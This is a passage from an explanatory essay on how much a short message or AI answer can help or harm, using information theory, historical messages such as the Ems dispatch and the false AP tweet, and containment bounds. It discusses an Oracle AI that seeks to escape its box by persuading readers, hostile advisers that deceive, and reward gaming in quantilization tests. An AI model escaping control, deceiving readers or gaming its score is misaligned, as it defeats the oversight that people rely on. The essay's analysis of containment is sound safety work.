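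Each bit tends to be worth less than the last. In the taxi example the gains are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Under the Shannon limit the curve never gets steeper, and Belavkin and colleagues treat its slope as the gain from one more unit of information, so the slope measures leverage at that point. They also work out the case of forecasting a quantity whose possible values follow a bell curve, where the aim is to minimise the typical error. Each bit can at best halve that error. If a river's peak height has a typical error of 80 centimetres with no forecast, 1 bit can cut it to 40, 2 bits to 20 and 3 bits to 10. They use this result to find the smallest error that any forecast of Bitcoin's daily price changes could have, given the information in past prices.

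*An Algorithm for Computing the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (Kamatsuka, Yoshida and colleagues, 2022) restates Stratonovich's finding that, for a given amount of information and a single decision, no answer beats a recommended action. An AI that tells the taxi driver where to wait does as well as one that uses the same number of bits to describe the passenger's likely movements. The paper also gives a procedure for computing the curve when it is too hard to work out by hand. A computer starts with a guess at how often the adviser should recommend each action, finds the best rule for matching actions to facts, updates the frequencies to fit that rule, and repeats until the result stops improving. Under the Shannon limit, this always converges on the correct result.

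Stratonovich's theory also has a lower curve, which gives the worst expected utility for a given number of bits. Belavkin uses the two curves to explain why people avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose, rather than to study advisers. But if the reader obeys every answer, the distance between the curves is the steering range. For the flood office, the upper curve goes from a cost of 5 million with no information to 0.5 million at 0.47 bits. Over the same range, the lower curve goes from 10 million to 14.5 million. Restricting what the AI's answers can reveal about the flood can narrow the gap from 14 million to 5 million, but no further.

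### What an answer adds to what the reader knows

In the flood example, the office has no information of its own beyond the 10% estimate, but most people who consult an AI already know something. Amin and colleagues therefore define the *marginal value* of an AI's answer as the value of the answer and the person's information together, minus the value of the person's information alone.

The marginal value can be higher than the answer's value to someone who knows nothing else. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and treatment makes sense only if the probability of disease is above 50%. A positive finding from either a doctor's examination or an AI's analysis of blood tests multiplies the odds of disease by 20. Either finding alone raises the probability to about 17%, which is too low to change the treatment, so neither source has any value alone. If the findings are independent, both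 together raise the probability to about 80% and the doctor treats, so each source is valuable to someone who already has the other.

An answer that repeats what the person already knows adds nothing, and it can do harm if the person counts it as new evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 25% chance of an infection, and a test triples the odds, raising the probability to 50%. An AI that has looked only at the same test then reports that an infection is likely. The report's marginal value is zero, but if the doctor treats it as fresh evidence, she triples the odds again and arrives at 75%. Suppose also that treating an infected patient gains 40 and treating a healthy one loses 60, so treatment is worthwhile only above 60%. She treats the patient, although the true probability is still 50%, and the expected result is 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = −10.

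Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect*, and they build it into a general account of how much an AI helps. The realised benefit is the marginal value of the AI's information minus a behavioural penalty for using it badly. If the penalty is larger, the person would have done better without the AI. How often that happens depends on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

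- With little overlap, the AI helps even people who ignore the correlation.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them.
- With high overlap, helping the person is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

They also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, provided it draws on the same pool of sources. The model covers only one kind of mistake, and the boundaries between these cases depend on its assumptions. It still shows that honest and accurate advice can do harm when the reader misjudges where it came from.

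Guo and colleagues offer a way to estimate the marginal value from records. They assume that whatever information people use will show up as variation in their decisions. The method has four steps:

1. Collect past cases with the person's decision, the AI's output and what turned out to be true.
2. Train one program to predict the truth from the person's decisions alone, and another to predict it from the decisions and the AI's output together.
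3. For each case, find the best action according to each program.
4. Compare the average payoffs. The difference is the most that the AI's output could add.

A low figure may mean that the AI's output is irrelevant or that people have already used it. In an online experiment, Guo and colleagues found that AI models with more of this added value improved people's decisions more. An explanation method that highlighted the added information also helped more than a standard one.

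A coarse decision can hide what a person knows, though. A doctor who is 51% sure of a diagnosis and one who is 99% sure may both write "treat". The method can't distinguish them, so it may credit the AI with information the doctor already had. The estimate is also an upper bound only on how much the AI can help, so an AI that adds nothing by this measure may still be able to mislead.

### Advice that ends the reader's own search

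Honest advice can also do harm by ending the reader's own search, as with the doctor who skipped a scan. *Does AI Help or Harm?* gives an example in which a patient has a mild illness (30% likely), a condition that makes treatment harmful (60%) or a severe illness (10%). Treating is worth 1, −3 and 3 respectively, and not treating is worth 0. A doctor on her own finds it worthwhile to run tests, which cost her 0.244, and her decisions are then worth 0.364 on average.

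Now an AI tells her, with perfect accuracy, whether the illness is severe. If it is, she treats at once. If it isn't severe, the odds are two to one that treatment would be harmful, and further tests no longer seem worthwhile, so she doesn't treat. Her decisions are now worth 10% × 3 = 0.300, a fall of 17.6%. Patients with the mild illness never get treated, although her own tests would have led her to treat some of them.

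As in the scan example, the doctor herself gains. Her result, minus the cost of the tests, rises from 0.120 to 0.300. The paper also gives an example that measures cost differently, and there the doctor's own result falls too.

The result holds only if looking further is costly, the measure of quality leaves that cost out, and there are at least three possible states of the world. The paper proves that with only two states, such as flood or no flood, advice never lowers the average quality of the decision. But the proof assumes that the cost of an inquiry depends on how much uncertainty it removes, so a check costs less when the person is already almost sure. The proof doesn't cover the doctor who skipped the scan, because her scan cost the same however sure she was.

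The flood office could be in her position. Suppose it can pay a survey team 2 million to find out for certain whether a flood is coming. Without an AI, it pays for the survey and evacuates only if a flood is coming, which costs 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 million on average, compared with 5 million for always evacuating. Now suppose an AI recommends evacuating 10% of the time, when the chance of a flood is 91%, and staying the other 90%, when the chance is 1%. The office skips the survey and follows the AI's recommendation. Its average total cost falls from 2.5 million to 1.4 million, but the cost of floods and evacuations alone rises from 0.5 million to 1.4 million. About 1 time in 110, a flood hits a town that the office hasn't evacuated.

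Advice can also redirect a search without ending it. In another of the paper's examples, a triage worker sorts cases into three urgent categories, worth 30 each if she gets them right, and a routine one worth 5. An AI changes how likely the routine category looks, so she spends some of her attention on it, and her overall result falls by about 0.6%. In the model, this can't happen if every category is worth the same.

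The paper proves that, wherever harmful advice is possible, there is a way of making the advice steadily more informative that first worsens decisions and only later improves them. Making advice easier to understand can also worsen decisions, because readers rely on it sooner and check less. The reader loses nothing by giving up her own search only if the AI reveals everything relevant.

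## What brief messages have done in the past

The stakes in the flood office example are invented, so it doesn't show whether leverage that high occurs in practice. This section looks at six brief messages whose consequences historians and economists have traced. They came from people rather than AI systems, but their leverage is calculated the same way.

The bit counts use the earlier estimate of 1.3 bits per character. Five of the six counts are rough and are based on an English original or a translation from German. Petrov's report counts as one bit because it had only two possible answers.

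| Message | Words | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bismarck's press release about a meeting at Ems, 1870 | 105 | 800 |
| Zimmermann's telegram to Mexico, 1917 | 160 | 1,200 |
| Petrov's report of a false alarm, 1983 | – | 1 |
| Schabowski's "immediately, without delay", 1989 | 3 | 30 |
| Draghi's promise to preserve the euro, 2012 | 23 | 150 |
| The false Associated Press tweet, 2013 | 12 | 90 |

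Together they come to about 2,300 bits. At the same rate, a single 500-word page holds 3,900.

### Two telegrams before two wars

In July 1870 King Wilhelm I of Prussia was staying at the spa town of Ems. One of his relatives had accepted the throne of Spain, but the family had withdrawn the acceptance after France protested. The French ambassador, Count Benedetti, stopped the king on the promenade and asked him to promise never to approve such a candidacy again. The king refused, and afterwards sent an adjutant to tell Benedetti that he had nothing further to say. Heinrich Abeken, an official at Ems, telegraphed an account to the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, and let him decide whether to publish it.

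*Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch* contains both Abeken's telegram, about 250 words in English, and the 105 words that Bismarck gave the press. Abeken had explained that the king wouldn't see Benedetti again because the prince's family had confirmed that the candidacy was over and Benedetti already knew this. Bismarck left the explanation out, so the refusal read as a snub.

Bismarck changed Abeken's text mostly by cutting, and choosing whether to keep or drop each of 250 words takes at most 250 bits. In his *Memoirs* (1906), he claimed to have only struck out words, but the opening clause, about Spain officially informing France, has no counterpart in Abeken's text. Bismarck told his dinner guests, two generals, that the text would reach Paris before midnight and act like a red rag on a bull. France declared war six days later.

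Bismarck's edited dispatch pushed both France and Germany towards war. According to a commentary on *Ems Dispatch, Bismarck's Edited Version*, the French took it as proof that the Prussian king had rudely rejected a sincere attempt to settle the dispute, and it also offended German honour.

Bismarck believed that Prussia could avoid war only by giving up its honour. If he was right, the press release changed when the war began and which side looked like the attacker, but not whether it happened. The appearance of French aggression may have mattered a great deal. According to the introduction to the two texts, it helped bring all the German states into the war and, in 1871, into a new German Empire. Bismarck's account is weak evidence about what would have happened without the press release, since he wrote it long afterwards and had reason to present the war as both inevitable and his own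 achievement.

In January 1917 Germany was about to begin unrestricted submarine attacks on shipping, which were likely to bring the United States into the First World War. Arthur Zimmermann, its foreign secretary, sent a telegram telling the German minister in Mexico to offer an alliance if the United States entered the war. Mexico would get money and a free hand to reconquer Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers intercepted the telegram, and Britain held it for more than a month before passing it to President Wilson. American newspapers published it on 1 March, and Congress declared war on 6 April.

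Historians disagree about how much the Zimmermann telegram mattered. The National Archives' *Zimmermann Telegram* quotes David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, who thought that no other single piece of codebreaking had "such enormous consequences". Thomas Boghardt, who had access to German diplomatic archives, concluded that the telegram changed few minds. Ehrman's *The Zimmermann Telegram* (2013) summarises Boghardt's argument that the uproar was short and that Wilson asked for war because of German submarine attacks. Boghardt also checked the editorials of leading American newspapers and found that few changed their position. The Washington Times (2012) quotes him as saying that the United States would certainly have entered the war anyway, and that the telegram hastened this "perhaps only by a few weeks".

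The chronology in Bellamy's *The Zimmermann Telegram* (2016) mostly fits Boghardt's view. On the day of publication the House voted 403 to 13 to arm merchant ships, but the Senate still blocked the bill. Many people suspected a British hoax until Zimmermann admitted on 3 March that he had written the telegram. A majority of Wilson's cabinet called for war on 20 March, after German submarines had sunk three American ships. Against that view, Wilson cited the telegram when he asked Congress for war. Boghardt's evidence is stronger than Kahn's because it compares opinion before and after publication.

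If the United States was already 95% likely to enter the war, the telegram's pragmatic information about that decision was at most log2(1/0.95) = 0.07 bits, although its text contained about 1,200 bits. The telegram did not persuade its intended reader, Mexico's president. He asked a military commission to study the offer and rejected it because Mexico's army was too weak.

### An alarm and a press conference

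In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system signaled that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not a handful, and no radar had confirmed the launch.

Specialists disagree about whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as the popular account holds. Some think that if he had confirmed the alarm, Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Others point out that Soviet forces planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory, that the computer passed the alarm upwards automatically, and that at least three more command centres would have assessed it. On this view, the leaders would at most have issued a preliminary order to prepare the missiles. The sceptics describe the procedure in more detail,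 but nobody knows what would have happened.

The leverage of his one-bit report depends heavily on who is right in this disagreement. Suppose that a nuclear war would have killed 100 million people. If a confirmed alarm would have led to war 1 time in 100, choosing "false" over "real" saved a million lives on average. If it would have led to war 1 time in 100,000, the choice saved 1,000 lives on average.

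A better documented case is the three-word answer that Günter Schabowski, a senior East German official, gave at a televised press conference on 9 November 1989. East Germany was losing many citizens through neighbouring countries, and its government had decided to let them leave directly. Schabowski read out the new regulation, which allowed people to apply for travel permits and told police offices to issue visas for permanent exit without delays. The Wilson Center's transcript, *Günter Schabowski's Press Conference in the GDR International Press Center* (1989), records that when a journalist asked when the regulation came into effect, he looked through his papers and replied that, according to his information, it was "immediately, without delay". If the journalists thought any day in the next month was equally likely, that answer carried about 5 bits of information.

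Schabowski said that he wasn't up to date on the question, and a colleague remarked quietly that the Council of Ministers had to decide. News reports left out these doubts and the need for a visa. According to the introduction to World History Commons' copy of the transcript (1989), Reuters reported incorrectly that East Germans could cross at any border crossing, and West German television announced that the Wall was opening. Hundreds of thousands of people went to see. The border guards had no orders, so they opened the gates.

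The government had already decided to let people leave, so Schabowski didn't cause the change in policy. But his announcement led people to skip the queue for visas and left the guards no time to receive instructions. The Wall might have stood longer if travel had begun in an orderly way, but we can't tell from the transcript how long.

### A promise that investors believed

In the summer of 2012 investors were charging Italy and Spain high interest rates because they feared that the countries might default or leave the euro. On 26 July Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told a conference in London that the bank was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro", within its mandate, and that it would be enough. *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference* (Draghi, 2012) is more than 1,000 words long, and other parts of it mattered too. Draghi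 also said that high borrowing costs for governments came within the mandate if they obstructed monetary policy, which suggested to bond traders what the bank might do.

BBC News' *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi* (2012) reported that the interest rate, or yield, on Spain's ten-year bonds fell from a record 7.6% to 7% after Draghi's speech. On 2 August the ECB announced that it might buy government bonds, and on 6 September it published the terms, which set no limit on the amount.

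*The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements* (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2014) measured the combined effect of the three announcements. It compared bond yields on those dates with yields on other days, controlling for 151 kinds of economic news that could have moved the market at the same time. Two-year yields in Italy and Spain fell by about 2 percentage points, and ten-year yields by about 1. A one-point fall saves 1 billion euros a year on every 100 billion of new ten-year borrowing. German and French two-year yields hardly moved. The falls in Italy and Spain persisted over a five-day window as well as a two-day one.

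They used a statistical model of the four economies to compare a scenario in which the ECB made no announcement with one in which two-year yields in Italy and Spain stayed about 2 points lower for three years. According to Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza's conference slides (2014), output after three years was 1.5% higher in Italy and 2% higher in Spain in the scenario with lower yields, with about an 80% probability that the effect was positive in each country. Almost two years after the announcements, no country had asked the ECB to buy any bonds under the programme.

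These figures don't isolate the speech from the two announcements that followed it. How much the promise to save the euro mattered in itself is also unclear. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen (2017), in *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases*, studied the programme together with an earlier one in which the ECB did buy bonds. They attribute only 13% of the fall in yields to a lower risk of countries leaving the euro, 37% to lower default risk, and the other half to reduced segmentation of the bond market. Segmentation means that only some investors will hold a given country's bonds.

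Draghi's words also differ from advice because he was announcing what his own institution might do, and the ECB had the power to buy bonds on a very large scale. A commentator who said the same 23 words would hardly have moved yields, and an AI that only answers questions is closer to the commentator.

### A false tweet and how fast it wore off

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency to post: "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured" (quoted by KQED). Nearly every American market fell within three minutes, according to Daily Maverick (2013). The Dow Jones index dropped from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1% (MPR News, *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account*, 2013).

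Reuters estimated that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 136.5 billion dollars in value. MIT Technology Review's *More Reasons to Clean Up Tweets* (2013) gave 180 billion, because it applied a 1% fall to all American companies. By either figure, a message of about 90 bits reduced market value by more than 1 billion dollars per bit.

The effect lasted only minutes. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reported that AP staff announced the hack within ten minutes and that the White House press secretary said the president was fine. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets. MIT Technology Review credited AP's correction with restoring the lost value within seven minutes. According to IBTimes UK's *False Tweet Concerning White House Causes Brief Upheaval On Financial Markets*, the S&P 500 closed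 up 1.04%.

The correction restored prices but didn't reverse the trades. An investor who sold $1 million of shares at the bottom and bought them back after the recovery lost about $10,000, which went to whoever traded with her. The tweet's leverage was therefore very large when measured at 1:10 p.m. and close to zero for the whole market by the evening, but the effect lasted for a few people who acted quickly.

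A similar mistake in 2025 took longer to correct. On 7 April, while share prices were falling because of new tariffs, X accounts claimed that President Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Hassett's actual answer had been noncommittal (Czopek, 2025, *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied amid false headlines*). The S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of that gain (Roberts, 2025, *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*). Both false posts were between 70 and 80 characters long, but the second moved the index about seven times as far.

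One reason the false tariff claim moved markets is that investors wanted to hear it. AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets before White House denied it* (2025) described a jittery market in which the confusion lasted less than half an hour. Another reason is that the claim seemed to have several sources. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion dollar market swings* (2025) reported that an account with more than 850,000 followers repeated the claim, analysts discussed it on the TV channel CNBC, and Reuters then published it, citing CNBC. Checking a second source helps only if it doesn't depend on the first, but a trader who saw all three might have counted them as separate confirmations, which is the correlation neglect described earlier.

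### Conditions for high leverage

Four conditions recur in these cases, though few of the cases meet all four.

| Message | Was the receiver ready to act? | Was the source trusted? | Time to check | Could the receiver undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ems | Yes, on both sides | Yes | Six days | No |
| Zimmermann | Yes, because of the submarines | Only after he admitted it | Five weeks | No |
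| Petrov | Disputed | Probably | Minutes | Not after a launch |
| Schabowski | Yes | Yes | Hours | No |
| Draghi | Yes | Yes | Weeks | Yes |
| AP tweet | Yes | Yes | About ten minutes | Mostly |

Readiness has the best support, because the Zimmermann telegram allows a direct comparison. Mexico and the United States read the same offer, and Mexico had no reason to doubt who had sent it. Mexico couldn't have won the war, so it didn't act, while the United States did because the submarine campaign had already brought it close to war.

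Trust matters because people who trust a source can act on its message without checking it. IBTimes UK reported that the false tweet jolted traders because it came from the verified account of a major news agency. By posting from AP's account, the hackers took advantage of the reputation AP had built over a long time.

A brief message can do harm even when there is time to check it. France had six days before it declared war in 1870, and its own ambassador, who had been at Ems, could have described what happened. Checking would have shown that the king had been more polite than the press release implied, but both publics were already angry. A check helps only if it finishes before the receiver does something irreversible. If the flood office's AI wrongly replies "evacuate" and a river gauge exposes the mistake within an hour, the office loses part of its 5 million. But if the AI wrongly replies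 "stay" and the office finds out when the water reaches the houses, it loses the full 100 million.

The AP tweet and the reports of Schabowski's press conference were both wrong about the facts, but only the reports had a lasting effect. Traders could buy back their shares within minutes, whereas the East German guards could hardly have sent the crowds home. The ECB's announcements also had a lasting effect, even though investors could have sold their bonds at any time. The ECB kept its promise in place, so investors who checked had no reason to sell.

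### Why famous messages are a biased sample

Historians study these messages because of what followed them. Suppose governments, banks and news agencies send 10,000 urgent short messages in a decade, and 10 of them each cause a loss of 1 billion while the rest cause none. The average loss per message is 1 million, but someone who studied only the 10 in the history books would estimate 1 billion, a thousand times too high.

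Some of the less consequential messages are on record. In January 1896 Kaiser Wilhelm II telegraphed Paul Kruger, president of the South African Republic, to congratulate him on repelling a raid from a British colony. The telegram caused great indignation in Britain, but Britain and Germany didn't go to war over it. Soviet early-warning systems produced other false alarms, and few people remember the officers who reported those. Altavilla and colleagues' slides also cover less dramatic ECB announcements. Over two days, Italian two-year yields fell by 0.23 percentage points around announcements of long-term loans to banks and by 0.24 around guidance on future interest rates, compared with 1.99 around the speech and the two announcements that followed it.

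The other difficulty is that a message may have triggered something that would have happened anyway. Suppose that in each week of a crisis there is a 10% chance that some incident starts a war and a 5% chance that the crisis passes. The chance that the crisis ends in war is then 67%. A message that starts the war at once raises that to 100%, which is 0.58 bits of pragmatic information. A historian who attributes the war entirely to the message overstates its effect on the probability of war threefold. In the cases where war would have happened anyway, the message brings it forward by just under seven weeks on average.

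A fair sample would include messages regardless of their consequences. A researcher could take every alarm that a warning centre passed upwards over ten years, or every statement by a central bank, including those that changed nothing. She would also need a record, made before each message arrived, of what the receivers were likely to do. Financial markets come close to providing one, because prices reflect what investors expect from minute to minute, but diplomatic crises usually leave no such record. Ideally, the receivers would be chosen at random, as they are in experiments on AI advice.

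If 1 message in 10,000 has a major effect, a researcher needs a sample of about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of including at least one such message. Her estimate of the average effect would still be poor, because one more or one fewer of these messages would change it a lot.

The famous cases can still disprove a claim that something is impossible. If a developer argued that an AI limited to 90 bits per answer couldn't move the stock market, the AP tweet would be a counterexample, at least for moves lasting a few minutes. The Petrov case doesn't disprove the claim that one bit could never start a nuclear war, because nobody observed what a confirmed alarm would have led to. The cases also don't set an upper limit on what a brief message can do, since larger effects than those on record may be possible.

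## Bounding what a short answer can do

A developer can bound what a short answer can do by restricting the answers a system may give and then working out the worst that anyone could do with them.

### The low-bandwidth Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke make pessimistic assumptions about their Oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it earns the highest possible reward by escaping from its box, and at least one of the messages it could write would lead someone to let it out. An Oracle that can write anything will write that message. Their "low-bandwidth Oracle" can only choose from a fixed list of answers, and the list leaves out every message that leads to escape. (Their other design, the counterfactual Oracle, shuts down before anyone reads its answer.)

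Nobody can check every possible message, so they suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and allowing only messages shorter than K. At the extreme, the Oracle can reply only "yes" or "no", and they think it highly unlikely that either word would get it released.

The list also helps to define the question. In one of their examples, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the developer wants to know whose shares will do best over the next week. The Oracle's reward is:

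R = (N − r) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one the Oracle named. With 101 companies, naming the best performer earns 1, naming the 51st earns 0.5 and naming the worst earns 0. The Oracle receives its reward at the end of the week, and nothing that happens later changes that reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this condition crucial, because an Oracle whose reward also depended on later answers could spread a dangerous message across several answers that each look harmless.

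Some questions have no obvious right answer to check against. *Contest*, which offers $1,000 for good questions to put to an Oracle, describes a funder choosing among a million research projects. The funder backs the project the Oracle names and another picked at random, and rewards the Oracle if its project turns out better. Naming one project in a million takes about 20 bits.

Giving an answer can also make it true. If investors buy shares in whichever company the Oracle names, it can earn a high reward by naming the one whose share price will react most. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

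The weakest assumption is that someone can estimate K. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer no method for doing so, and the historical cases are not reassuring, since Schabowski's reply carried only about 30 bits. Length may also be the wrong thing to estimate. If the question is "Should we connect you to the internet?", the answer "yes" is one bit long and could be the most dangerous message the Oracle sends. If the estimate of K is wrong, the design gives no indication of how large the risk is.

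### The M-times-p bound

A weaker assumption gives a numerical bound. Suppose the list has M answers, and a random choice from it would lead to some bad event, such as a patient's death, with probability p. The list may include dangerous answers, as long as a random choice rarely picks one when it would cause the event. Now suppose an adviser who knows everything about the situation chooses the worst answer instead.

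1. Take one situation. Each answer would lead to the bad event with some probability, and these probabilities are q₁, q₂ and so on up to q_M.
2. A random choice leads to the bad event with the average of these probabilities, (q₁ + … + q_M) / M.
3. The hostile adviser chooses the answer with the largest q. None of the probabilities is negative, so the largest can't exceed their sum, which is M times the average.
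4. The same is true in every situation, so it is true on average over all of them. The average for random choices is p, so the hostile adviser's average is at most M × p.

With four possible answers, a hostile adviser can at most quadruple the risk compared with choosing at random. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely situations, and in 8 of them exactly one answer is fatal. A random choice kills 0.2% of the time, while a hostile adviser who gives the fatal answer whenever there is one kills 0.8% of the time, four times as often. If instead 4 of the situations have two fatal answers each, a random choice still kills 0.2% of the time, but the adviser kills only 0.4% of the time.

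If the flood office obeys an AI that picks "evacuate" or "stay" at random, a flood hits a town full of people 5% of the time. With two possible answers, a hostile AI can at most double that to 10%, which it does by replying "stay" before every flood.

The same argument appears in statistics. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies analysts who keep testing new hypotheses on the same data and choose each one based on earlier results. Such an analyst can end up with a hypothesis that fits the data only by chance. If k bits are enough to record the earlier results, those results can lead to at most 2^k different next hypotheses. If each of these, fixed in advance, would mislead on at most a fraction β of datasets, then the one the analyst chooses misleads with probability at most 2^k × β. The proof makes no assumption about where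 the data come from or how the analyst chooses, so for an AI adviser the bound holds however intelligent the system is.

A 10-bit answer has 1,024 possible values. If p is one in a billion, the hostile adviser's limit is 1,024 in a billion, or about one in a million. The table keeps p at one in a billion and varies the length of the answer.

| Bits | Possible answers | Highest probability of the bad event |
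|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 in a billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 25 | about 34 million | about 3% |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | no limit |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | no limit |

The funder with a million projects is on the third row. From 30 bits upwards, M × p is greater than 1, so it puts no limit on the probability. A system that can type any letters or spaces reaches 30 bits at its seventh character. To keep the risk at one in a million with 100 bits, p would have to be below about 1 in 10³⁶. A 500-word page can carry up to 14,000 bits.

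For long texts, the bound M × p is uninformative even if p is tiny because random letters are almost always gibberish. If each answer is either dangerous or safe in a given situation, M × p is the average number of dangerous answers on the list. The set of all possible pages almost certainly includes at least one that would do serious harm if a given reader saw it on a given day, so M × p is about 1 or more.

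Refusals, delays and other extras count towards M. For example, sixty possible delays raise the limit for a 10-bit answer from 1 in a million to about 61 in a million. When the same user gets several answers, the factors multiply.

Limiting the average number of bits can't replace limiting M, the number of possible answers, because the average can stay low even if the AI occasionally sends a long message. An AI that replies "nothing to report" on 1,399 days and writes a full page, at 14,000 bits, on the next day has sent about 10 bits a day. Dwork and colleagues point out that if only the mutual information is limited, to k bits, an event with probability δ can become as likely as k / (2 log2(1/δ)). For 10 bits and a probability of one in a billion, that is about 17%, compared with about one in a million if the AI is limited to 1,024 answers.

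### Limiting the choice instead of the length

The derivation relies only on the fact that, with a short list, the hostile adviser can't make any answer more than M times as likely as a random choice would. Long answers can meet the same condition. Suppose a panel of doctors writes 1,024 one-page replies to a patient's question, and the AI can only name one of them by number. The patient reads a whole page, but the AI has made only a 10-bit choice. If a page by the panel leads to a disaster one time in a billion, the page the AI selects does so at most about one time in a million.

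*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines quantilization, a method that applies the same idea. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016. It takes human demonstrations, each with a score for how good it is, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, the system imitates one of the best 10%, so it takes no action more than ten times as often as the people did.

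If the demonstrations lose an average of k in ways the score leaves out, a quantilizer loses at most k / q on average in those ways. At q = 0.001, demonstrations that lose an average of 1 cent each could therefore lead to an average loss of 10 dollars. This bound requires that the score never understates how good an action is. If the score can understate by an unlimited amount as well as overstate, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

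Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball machine. In all three, a program that maximised the score found a way to game it. The hopping robot, for example, was scored on leaning forward, and it leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers, which limit the program's choice, prevented the worst of this behaviour and did better on the real objective in every task. But they clearly beat plain imitation of people only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

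### The min-capacity theorem

The M-times-p bound covers an adviser who wants to do harm. Another result, from quantitative information flow, limits how much good a short answer can do for its reader. Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures how much a program leaks about secret data. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, reports that researchers call this result the "miracle" theorem.

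The reader takes an action and receives a non-negative gain that depends on the action and the facts. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) describes the simplest case, in which she guesses a secret and gains 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. The theorem implies that a message chosen from M options can multiply her best expected gain by at most M.

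1. Let G be the best expected gain without a message.
2. Take one message and the action she chooses when she sees it. If she took that action every time, whatever the message, she would gain at least as much from it, because no gain is negative. But one fixed action can't earn more than G on average, so this message contributes at most G to her average gain.
3. There are M messages, so the total is at most M × G.

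In the flood example, let the gain be 100 minus the cost, in millions. Always evacuating gives 95, and following an AI that predicts floods perfectly gives 99.5, an increase of about 5%. The theorem's limit is 2 × 95 = 190, which is correct but so far above 99.5 that it is almost useless here.

The bound works much better when only one of many options has any value. Suppose guessing the right code out of a million equally likely ones wins a prize of 1 million. A single guess is worth 1 on average. An adviser who knows the code and can send 10 bits can divide the codes into 1,024 groups and say which group contains it. This raises the average value of the guess to 1,024, the most that 10 bits allow.

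The number of options gives the limit when messages are perfectly reliable. For noisy messages, a tighter limit is the sum of each message's probability in the situation where it is most likely. The jumpy AI always warns before a flood and stays quiet 80% of the time when no flood is coming, so its limit is a factor of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The reticent AI warns before only half the floods and never raises a false alarm, so its factor is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The *min-capacity* is the base-2 logarithm of this factor, about 0.85 bits for the jumpy AI and 0.58 for the reticent one, although both have a bandwidth of one bit.

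Security researchers adopted this measure because counting the average bits leaked had misled them. Mestel describes an example by Geoffrey Smith in which a system reveals the whole secret one time in eight. By Shannon's measure it looks largely secure, because the system removes only an eighth of the uncertainty on average.

The theorem also covers uses that the designer never thought of, so an auditor who knows the min-capacity of an AI's answers doesn't need to know what the reader will use them for. In an example from Bordenabe and colleagues, a man has the same password, A, B or C, on Facebook and Twitter. Facebook forces him to choose a different one, and someone looking over his shoulder learns one letter that he didn't choose. If that letter is A, then A is the most likely old password, which he still uses on Twitter. The chance of guessing his Twitter password rises from 1/3 to 1/2.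 This increase, a factor of 1.5, is the most the formula allows for what the onlooker saw, even though Twitter had no part in the change.

The limit applies to the average over all messages, and a single message can exceed it. Suppose an AI can reply only "the code is 123456" or "the code is something else". On average this doubles the chance of a correct guess, from one in a million to two in a million. But in the rare case that the AI gives the code, a correct guess is certain. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, study a measure that uses the most revealing message instead of the average. They also prove a limit like the min-capacity theorem for a different kind of gain, which depends on how likely the reader was to guess correctly.

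### Whose effect each result limits

The two results are easy to confuse because both contain the factor M. In the M-times-p bound, the adviser may know everything but can take only M actions. In the min-capacity theorem, the reader may have any number of actions but receives only one of M messages, and she knows what each message means.

The min-capacity theorem therefore doesn't limit the harm that deception can do. If the flood office believes a hostile AI, the office's expected gain falls from 95 to 85.5, and the theorem would allow it to fall to zero. The M-times-p bound doesn't show whether an honest adviser with a short list would be worth consulting.

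The min-capacity theorem can still be relevant to safety, because the reader may be the dangerous party. If a thief asks an AI for help with the code, the theorem limits how useful a 10-bit answer can be to him, whatever the AI intends.

### Where p comes from

The M-times-p bound needs a value for p, and low values are hard to establish. If 3,000 random answers lead to no disaster, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 1 in 1,000. For a 10-bit list, M is 1,024, so the bound is above 100% and gives no useful limit. Showing with the same confidence that p is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion trials without a disaster.

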